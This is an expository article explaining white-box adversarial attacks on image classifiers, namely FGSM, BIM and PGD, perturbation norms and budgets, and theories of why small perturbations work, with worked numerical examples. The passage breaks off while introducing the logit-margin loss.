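# White-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers and the perturbations they produce

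## What a white-box attack is given and what it looks for

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it correctly. For an image classifier, the alteration is a small change to the pixel values, called the perturbation, and an attack is a procedure for finding one. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one the attacker chose beforehand.

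In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the classifier's outputs and its gradients, which measure how fast those outputs change as each pixel value changes. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define the term more broadly, as complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. The two definitions are equivalent for most purposes, since an attacker uses the parameters to compute the gradients. Assuming this access is less generous to the attacker than it looks because, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, someone who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and use the result against the original.

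### Pixels, logits and two kinds of gradient

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, a vector x with n entries. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Three datasets are common in this field. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, so n = 784. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, so n = 3,072. ImageNet contains larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes, which many networks take at 224×224 pixels, so n = 150,528. Ordinary image files store each number in 8 bits, from 0 to 255. Researchers studying attacks usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1.

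From x the network computes one raw score for each class, the logit z_c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1, and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and it is negative when the classifier is wrong. A loss function scores the answer with a single number, usually the cross-entropy L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability given to the true class y. This loss is close to zero when p_y is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

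Training holds the images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attack can use the same loss, but it holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, which has one entry for every pixel value. It then changes the pixels to raise the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that passes derivatives backwards through the layers, can compute either gradient.

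A classifier with only three pixels makes the difference concrete, and it will serve as the worked example from here on. Its pixels a, b and c hold 8-bit levels, and its score is

s = 2a − b + 0.5c − 154

The classifier gives the correct label only when s is at least 0. If the other class has a constant logit of 0, s is the logit margin. The image to attack is uniform grey, (128, 128, 128), for which s = 256 − 128 + 64 − 154 = 38. The derivatives of s with respect to the three weights are the pixel values, (128, 128, 128), and the derivatives with respect to the three pixels are the weights, (2, −1, 0.5). Darkening a by one level therefore lowers s by 2, brightening b by one level lowers it by 1, and darkening c by one level lowers it by 0.5. This image gradient is the same everywhere, which makes the example easy to follow by hand. In a deep network, the gradient differs from one image to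 the next and is accurate only close to the image where the attacker computed it.

### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial examples in deep networks. They used L-BFGS, an optimisation method, to look for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found a nearly invisible change for every image they tried, on several MNIST networks, the ImageNet network AlexNet, and a very large network trained on YouTube images. Over 64 AlexNet examples, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, which is less than two levels out of 255.

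Two of the MNIST networks misclassified every training image after adversarial changes averaging about 0.06, but misclassified none under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Some adversarial examples also misled networks they were not built for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Examples built for the first network misled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 raised these rates to 43% and 2.7%. The perturbations' effect therefore did not depend entirely on a single training run, although most did not mislead the other network without being enlarged.

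### Two ways to state the problem

Write δ for the perturbation, so that the attacked image is x + δ, and ‖δ‖ for its size under whichever measure the attacker has picked. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε in advance and looks for the worst result within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

A minimum-norm attack fixes the result and looks for the cheapest way to get there:

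minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

For a targeted attack with target t, the fixed-budget problem becomes minimising L(x + δ, t), and the minimum-norm problem requires label(x + δ) = t. The 2013 search was a targeted, minimum-norm attack. Both problems include the range constraint because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. In the three-pixel example, the range is 0 to 255, so grey pixels at 128 can move far in either direction. A black pixel can only increase, even if the gradient indicates that lowering it would help the attack.

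In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) treat the two kinds of attack as one problem with two conflicting aims, a confident misclassification and a small perturbation. They also show how to compare results between the two kinds. A minimum-norm attack yields a distance for each image, and the share of images whose distance is at most ε is its attack success rate at that budget. The median distance is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. Cinà and colleagues count every test image, including those the model misclassifies without any perturbation, so one minus their success rate is the robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly.

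No one can compute an exact solution to either problem for a large network. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that with the usual limits on perturbation size, computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. A failed attack therefore proves little by itself, because a better one might have succeeded. Any robust accuracy measured by attacking is an upper bound on the true figure.

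### Measuring the size of a change

Nearly all of this work measures perturbations with a family of norms. For p of 1 or more,

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and p = 2 gives the L2 norm, the Euclidean distance. As p grows without limit, the formula tends to the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. L0 is the number of values that change at all. It is still called a norm, though it isn't a true one, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change its L0 value. For colour images, L0 can be counted in different ways. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, while some other attacks count the values separately.

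Perturbations become denser as the norm changes from L0 through L1 and L2 to L∞. An L0 attack may turn a few pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. With L∞, there is no reason to leave any pixel unchanged, because the norm measures only the largest change made to any pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the usual argument for L∞ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react when every value changes by less than that. The budgets in common use are well above 1/255. MNIST digits leave room for larger changes than photographs do. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 for MNIST on the 0-to-1 scale, a quarter of the way from black to white. They justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are in effect either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered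 digits without difficulty.

The reference point for photographs is RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose main table covers untargeted L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and colleagues, who set it up, took their budgets from existing literature, where the limits were meant to prevent any permitted change from altering an image's true label. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the tracks for small perturbations as of July 2026: 98 models for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 at L2 0.5, 38 for CIFAR-100 (the same size of image, in 100 classes) at L∞ 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet at L∞ 4/255. MNIST has no track. The most robust model in the CIFAR-10 L∞ track classified 93.6% of clean test images correctly and 75.28% under attack.

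Newer papers use budgets in the same range. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) used L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured ImageNet models at 4/255.

| Dataset | Values per image | Customary budget | L2 norm if every value moves by the full L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | L∞ 0.25 | 7.0 |
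| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | L∞ 8/255, or L2 0.5 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 150,528 | L∞ 4/255 | 6.1 |

The last column uses the formula ε√n, which is the L2 norm when all n values change by the same amount ε. A change of 8/255 in every value therefore has an L2 norm of 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74 on a 32×32 colour image and 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2 on a 224×224 one. The visible strength is the same in both cases, so an L2 norm means little without the image size.

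Every perturbation within L∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74, but an L2 budget of 1.74 also allows perturbations outside that L∞ limit, such as changing a single colour value from black to white. The L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 127 levels in one colour value or about 2.3 levels in all of them. On the whole, the L2 test is milder. Bunzel found an average robust accuracy of 76.4% across the models in the L2 track and 53.4% in the L∞ track, though the two tracks don't have the same models.

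The scale used for the perturbation budget causes more confusion than the choice of norm. A budget of 8 levels in an 8-bit image is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a 0-to-1 scale, and some networks shift and rescale their inputs again before the first layer. Goodfellow and colleagues reported CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.1, but they had preprocessed the images to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so that ε is not a tenth of the range from black to white.

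None of these norms closely matches human perception. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, observe that changing the top left pixel by ε and changing every pixel by ε give the same L∞ norm, though nobody would see the two changes as equally large. Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of the norms is the right one, and used three of them because earlier work had.

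### Why small changes are enough

The best-known explanation of why small perturbations work needs only a linear score w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the score rises most when every value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, for a total increase of ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). If the n weights have mean absolute size m, this increase is εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the perturbation's L∞ size stays at ε however many pixel values there are, while its effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

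In the three-pixel example, the absolute weights add up to 3.5, so changing each pixel by up to ε levels can lower the score by 3.5ε. A change of eight levels lowers s from 38 to 10, which leaves the label the same, while eleven levels lower it to −0.5 and change the label. An inconspicuous change has little effect with only three inputs, but the effect grows with the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a budget of 8/255 and a mean absolute weight of 0.01 let the score move by about 1. For an ImageNet image with the same mean weight, a budget of 4/255 lets it move by nearly 24.

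The same arithmetic explains why random noise is weak. If each value moves by ε in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected change in the score is zero, and its typical size is about εm√n when the weights are similar in magnitude. The chosen perturbation changes the score about √n times as much, where √n is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are linear enough to be misled by perturbations computed from a linear approximation. They attributed this to designers favouring components that behave almost linearly and so are easy to train. They also found that such perturbations misled many networks.

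Tanay and Griffin disputed the dimension argument. They argued that if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as n grows, the clean score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between perturbation and score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 and trained a linear classifier at each size. The L2 perturbation needed to misclassify 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, or about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. They also built a problem with no adversarial examples, in which half of each image is noise and the other half is plain black or plain white. A linear classifier learns to use the plain half, and any change that fools it turns that half visibly grey. In their view, adversarial examples arise where the classifier's boundary lies close to the data, tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary.

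The objection holds for enlarged digits, where the extra pixels repeat what the old ones contained and the weights line up with the image. It does not apply when the weights are random with respect to the image, because the clean score then grows only like √n, and a perturbation that is small relative to the image can overturn it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in convolutional networks, the standard type for images, with random weights, one gradient step flips the label with high probability at an L2 distance of order ‖x‖/√n. The proof covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU. It shows that the weakness can arise without training, but not how much training adds to it.

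*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly by computing exactly how networks behave along straight lines from an image. It found more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in a random one, and networks trained to resist attacks behaved more linearly than ordinary ones. These results refute the strict form of the account, in which an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece of the function. The slope may still change little from piece to piece, and an attack needs only a slope that remains useful over a short distance.

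Other explanations concern what a network has learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the weakness to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that people do not notice. Two more recent papers point to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Activating one feature then partly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these small interferences. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied superposition in toy models and found that vulnerability generally rose with it. Their evidence from a real image network was indirect and suggested only that robust training reduces superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) concludes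 that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and presents it as a complement to the older explanations.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation instead. They sampled images to which a standard CIFAR-10 network gives a class more than 90% probability, most of which look like noise to a person. These images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, while natural photographs of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these regions had lower dimension, as the theory predicts, but the correlation does not show which causes the other. These accounts overlap more than they conflict, and Gorton and Lewis are probably right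 that none is generally accepted.

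## Raising the loss within a fixed budget: FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fixed-budget problem is intractable for a deep network but would be easy if the loss were linear in the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as linear and solves the resulting problem once. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) do this repeatedly in small steps, recomputing the gradient at each step.

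### The best single step

Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL at the original image. Near that image, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker can only influence the sum, so the task is to make it as large as the budget allows. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others, and the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The best perturbation is therefore

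δ = ε · sign(g)

where sign(gᵢ) is 1, −1 or 0. This is the FGSM perturbation, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. It raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The size of a derivative has no effect on how far its pixel moves. Once one pixel has moved by ε, moving the others just as far leaves the L∞ norm unchanged, so even a pixel with a tiny derivative is worth moving all the way.

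Finally, the attack clips the new pixel values to the allowed range. If the loss is linear, the result is still optimal, because each pixel moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss.

An L2 budget links the pixels, since moving one of them leaves less room for the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂, and the two sides are equal only when δ points along g and has length ε. The best L2 step is the normalised gradient:

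δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Here each pixel moves in proportion to its derivative. Clipping can make this step slightly worse than the best one, because a pixel that reaches black or white leaves budget that other pixels could have used. The two steps are easy to confuse in print. For example, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) gives the FGSM formula without the sign function, which makes it a plain gradient step whose length depends on the scale of the gradient.

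In the three-pixel example, the other class has a logit of 0, so the cross-entropy loss is L = log(1 + e^(−s)) and its gradient is −(1 − p_y) × (2, −1, 0.5). Because 1 − p_y is positive, the gradient's signs are (−1, +1, −1), so FGSM darkens a and c and brightens b. With ε = 8, it produces (120, 136, 120), which lowers the score by 16 + 8 + 4 = 28 and fails. With ε = 11, it produces (117, 139, 117), which lowers the score by 22 + 11 + 5.5 = 38.5 and succeeds.

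The weights have an L2 norm of √5.25 ≈ 2.29, so an L2 step with a budget of 17 levels lowers the score by about 39, which is also enough. The perturbation is roughly (−14.8, +7.4, −3.7). It changes *a* by more than the successful FGSM perturbation does, and *c* by much less. Its L2 norm is smaller than that of the FGSM perturbation (17 compared with 19.1), but its L∞ norm is larger (14.8 compared with 11).

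At a score of 38, the factor 1 − p_y is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. In exact arithmetic, the sign function removes this factor, but ordinary floating-point precision rounds p_y to 1 and makes the gradient exactly zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. Using a different loss, such as the logit margin, avoids this.

### What one step achieved

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on models that are now mainly of historical interest. With ε = 0.25 on the MNIST test set, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1 on the preprocessed scale.

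FGSM also raised the error rate of a logistic regression model, trained to separate 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The model's score is linear and the loss depends only on the score, so no other perturbation within the L∞ budget raises the loss more.

On ImageNet, FGSM's single step gained little from a larger budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, reported an error rate of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels out of 255. If the loss were close to linear over that range, a budget sixteen times larger should have caused a much higher error rate.

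Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested larger budgets in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacking Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budgets, and accuracy then stayed roughly constant up to a budget of 32 levels. It fell slowly to almost zero as the budget grew to 128, but by then the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too.

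### Repeating the step

BIM, also known as I-FGSM, is the remedy that Kurakin and colleagues introduced in the physical-world paper. It takes many small sign steps, computes the gradient again after each one, and clips the image whenever it leaves the budget. PGD uses the same loop, usually from a random starting point:

```
input: image x, label y, budget ε, step size α, number of steps T

δ ← 0                                   start point for BIM
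δ ← random, each entry in [−ε, ε]       start point for PGD
δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x               keep the start in pixel range

repeat T times:
    g ← ∇ₓL(x + δ, y)                   gradient at the current image
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)                 step
    δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)                  projection onto the budget
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x           clipping to the pixel range

return x + δ
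```

Projection moves a point to the nearest point that satisfies the budget. For L∞, the permitted perturbations form a box, and clipping each coordinate to its limits gives the nearest point in that box. Together, the two clipping operations in the loop give the exact projection onto the images that satisfy both the budget and the pixel range.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this loop is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimisation method, applied to the negative of the loss. This is why the name includes "descent" even though the attack increases the loss. The name alone does not indicate whether an attack had a random start. The cleverhans library treats the random start as an optional setting of PGD, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient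 Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for runs that begin at the original image.

On a linear score, repeated steps do no better than a single step. With ε = 8 and steps of two levels, BIM lowers the three-pixel score from 38 to 31, 24, 17 and then 10. By then it is at the same corner of the box that FGSM reaches in one step. The gradient has the same signs there, so any further step would leave the box, and the projection cancels it.

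A small bend in the score changes this. Suppose the classifier also adds 0.1(b − 128)² to s. At the grey image the new term and its derivative are both zero, so the score is still 38 and the gradient is still (2, −1, 0.5). FGSM with ε = 16 produces (112, 144, 112), for which s = 7.6. Brightening b lowers the score only up to b = 133, and FGSM has gone far past that point. BIM with the same budget and steps of four levels goes as follows:

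| Step | a | b | c | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 38 |
| 1 | 124 | 132 | 124 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 120 | 136 | 120 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 116 | 132 | 116 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 112 | 136 | 112 | −3.6 |
| 5 | 112 | 132 | 112 | −4.4 |
| 6 | 112 | 136 | 112 | −3.6 |

After the second step, the derivative for b has changed sign, so BIM reverses the direction in which it changes b. The label has changed by the fourth step. From then on, a and c stay at their limits while b alternates between 132 and 136, because a fixed step of four levels cannot reach 133.

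Real networks are nonlinear enough for the difference to be large. Mądry and colleagues trained three versions of a wide residual network, one on clean images, one on FGSM examples and one on PGD examples, and attacked each on the full CIFAR-10 test set with a budget of 8 levels. Training a classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns is called adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | FGSM after a small random move | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
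|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples shows most clearly why a one-step attack is a poor test of robustness. It classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones but got every PGD image wrong. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones with ImageNet, and named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to make a simple, predictable change, and they believe that a network trained on such changes learns to infer the label from them. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, or a one-step attack that did not use the true label. They also found that one-step training gave no real protection against iterative attacks. A network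 trained on one-step targeted examples kept 74.0% accuracy against that attack at a perturbation size of four pixel levels, but only 7.5% against its iterative version.

On the network trained with PGD, the results of one-step and twenty-step attacks differ by only about ten points. Mądry and colleagues observed that for small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples.

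BIM and PGD can reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, attacked a ResNet-18, a common residual network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy fell from 90.47% to 0.11% under ten steps of BIM and to 0.07% under twenty steps of PGD. In the 2016 ImageNet experiments, accuracy under BIM had stopped falling at about 26%, even with a budget of 16 levels. The later figures suggest that this plateau was due to the early set-up and not a general limit of repeated sign steps.

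### Step size, number of steps and starting point

An attack that starts at the original image and takes T steps of size α can move a pixel by at most αT, so αT has to be at least ε for the attack to use its whole budget. From a random start, a pixel may have to move up to 2ε, from one edge of the box to the other.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one level per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, with ε in levels, so ε = 8 gives 10 steps and ε = 16 gives 20. They chose this rule by judgement, to reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and seven steps of two levels with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. A pixel would need 60 steps on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10 to cross the whole box, so neither setting allows it. Their stronger tests used up to 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

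More recent work tends to set the step as a fraction of the budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used 0.15ε with 20 steps for most white-box tests. Doldo and colleagues used ε/4, as did *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study of Fashion-MNIST clothing images. A large step reaches the edge of the budget quickly but overshoots narrow peaks in the loss. In the bent example, a step of one level would settle on b = 133, but it would need 16 steps to bring a and c to their limits. Later attacks shrink the step automatically during the run.

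Successful attacks usually need only a few steps. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps per image on 12 adversarially robust networks from RobustBench. Among the images that ended up misclassified, the median was two or three steps on every network. But a few images can take thousands of steps, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so the usual advice is to run at least 1,000 steps on every image that the network still classifies correctly.

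Much of that computation is wasted because PGD, when it fails, often ends up cycling between a few points on the surface of the box, as in the bent example. With a fixed step and no further randomness, an attack that returns to an earlier point gets the same gradient and repeats the same path. Doldo and colleagues stopped each attack at the first repeated point. Robust accuracy was exactly the same, and the total number of steps fell by 42% to 96% on ten of the 12 networks. On two CIFAR-100 networks it fell by less than 2%, because the attack rarely cycled.

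A random start makes it possible to run the attack several times from different places and keep the worst result for each image. This can only help the attacker, at a cost proportional to the number of runs. On their PGD-trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured these robust accuracies:

| Attack on the MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
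| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Restarts also raised success rates in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025). It used three random starts per image against vision transformers, which are image networks built on attention layers, and against CLIP, which matches images with text. Doldo and colleagues found much smaller gains on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. Jumping to a new random point after each cycle, within a total of 500 steps, lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with a single run. Restarts probably help most where single runs end at very different losses, which an attacker can learn only by trying several.

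### L2 and targeted versions

Changing the norm changes two lines of the loop. The L2 step is α · g/‖g‖₂, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

Normalising matters because the cross-entropy gradient of a confidently classified image can be extremely small, so a raw gradient step would barely change the image. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards can only bring pixels closer to their original values, so the result stays within the L2 budget. It may not be the nearest permitted point, because shrinking the perturbation and then clipping is not the same as projecting onto both limits at once.

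For a targeted attack, the loop uses the target label t in the loss and steps downhill:

δ ← δ − α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, t))

Kurakin and colleagues used this on ImageNet because untargeted attacks there tend to produce dull mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability for the clean image. This iterative least-likely-class attack was also stronger than BIM. With a budget of eight levels, it reduced the undefended Inception network's accuracy to 1.8%, compared with 26.4% under BIM. These figures count images that the network still labelled correctly, so they do not show how often the attack reached its target.

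With only two classes, as in the three-pixel example, making the other class more likely is the same as making the true class less likely, so the targeted and untargeted attacks move the pixels in the same direction. But the targeted gradient has the factor p_y in place of 1 − p_y. At the grey image p_y is almost exactly 1, so the targeted attack moves the pixels even though rounding stopped the untargeted attack.

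### What many random starts find

PGD finds only a nearby local maximum of the loss, and a deep network's loss can have many, so a single run might stop far below the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by restarting PGD from random points in the box around the same image, both for networks trained on clean images and for networks trained on PGD examples.

The first experiment ran PGD 20 times on each image. The loss rose at a similar rate in every run and soon levelled off. The second experiment ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers, and were much lower on PGD-trained networks than on normally trained ones.

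The runs ended at different points, which were about as far apart as random points in the box, with angles near 90° between them. Along a straight line from one final point to another, the loss fell and then rose again, as it would between two separate peaks. Even at its lowest on that line, the loss was considerably higher than at a random point in the box. Some perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so a single gradient step would not have taken them in that direction.

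*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also found different successful perturbations for the same image, using a different search with 1,000 random seeds per image. The search changes one pixel value at a time and keeps the change if the loss does not fall.

Because the peaks were far apart but almost equal in height, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the image would find significantly better maxima than PGD. They called such an attack a first-order adversary. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD would resist all first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where security means resisting any adversary with limited computing power. They conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist, but argued that first-order methods would have trouble finding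 them, since 100,000 restarts had found none.

The most direct evidence against the conjecture came two years later, in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019). Wang, Chen and colleagues picked two MNIST images and repeated the test with 100,000 starts on each. PGD never changed the label, and its final losses, all between 0 and 1, were tightly clustered as in the original experiment. From the same 100,000 starts, their own interval attack changed the label more than 50,000 times.

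The interval attack computes two parallel lines guaranteed to enclose the network's output over a small region around the current image, and uses their slope in place of the gradient. For example, if the output for inputs x between 0 and 1 lies between 2x and 2x + 3, the slope is 2, regardless of small bumps in the true output. After a few steps along such slopes, the attack switches to ordinary PGD. Plain gradient steps could therefore reach the higher peaks, provided they started in the right region.

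Wang and colleagues chose the two images from those on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded, so the experiment shows that such images exist, not that they are common. Whether the interval attack counts as first-order is also debatable. Wang and colleagues say that it uses only first-order information, but the slope of a bound over a region is more than the gradient of the loss at a point, which is all that the conjecture allows. Either way, the experiment undermines the reasoning behind the conjecture, because the losses from 100,000 random starts clustered closely even though much higher losses existed elsewhere in the box.

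Durgule's results suggest similar caution about the loss curve. The loss levelled off within 20 steps on all the Fashion-MNIST networks tested, and the average curves looked alike for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. A plateau shows that PGD has stopped making progress, which could be because the network is robust or because the attack is stuck.

Two public contests give a fair idea of how much PGD misses on average. *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited others to attack a PGD-trained network at ε = 0.3. FGSM left 96.36% of test images correctly classified, a single 100-step run of PGD left 92.52%, and 50 restarts lowered this to 89.62%. The interval attack reached 88.42% in February 2019. The best entry before the contest closed in 2022 came in August 2021 and reached 88.00%, which is 1.62 points below what PGD with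 restarts had achieved at the start.

The companion contest, *CIFAR10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), shows a similar pattern at a budget of 8 levels. The model classified 55.55% of images correctly under FGSM, 47.04% under 20 steps of PGD, and 45.21% with ten restarts. The best entry by August 2018 lowered accuracy by only another half a point, to 44.71%.

For networks trained on PGD examples, the practical version of the conjecture has held up fairly well, and PGD with restarts gives a robust accuracy close to the lowest that any attack has found. The conjecture does not hold as well for every defence. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined networks whose training added constraints on the logits. Two of these methods distorted the loss surface so that PGD with default settings failed on images that had adversarial examples nearby. PGD found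 those examples after many restarts and a search over its settings.

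## Choosing the loss, the step size and the restarts

An attacker using PGD must choose a loss, a step size and a number of restarts. The loss usually matters most. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked one CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy was 89.48% when the attack used cross-entropy and less than 1% with a different loss.

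### Why cross-entropy can fail

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is the softmax probability minus the true label's indicator, so it is p_y − 1 for the true class and p_i for every other class i. Carrying this back to the pixels gives

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

If there are two classes and the true class's logit is 20 higher, the wrong class has a probability of 1/(1 + e²⁰), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and both terms of the cross-entropy gradient are multiplied by that probability. This scaling doesn't affect steps that use only the gradient's sign, unless the gradient becomes so small that rounding changes it.

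In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, and the true class's term disappears from the gradient. The attack can still raise the wrong classes' logits, but the gradient no longer lowers the true class's logit. The remaining terms vanish when the gap reaches roughly 90 to 100, because the wrong classes' probabilities are then too small to store. The three-pixel attack stalled sooner, at a gap of 38, because its wrong class has a constant logit and so contributes no gradient.

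Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 10, 100 or 1,000, which doesn't change the network's predictions. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 steps of PGD were ineffective. Dividing the logits made the same attack much stronger.

### Two losses that use the logits directly

The logit-margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the logit margin with its sign reversed:

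margin loss = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

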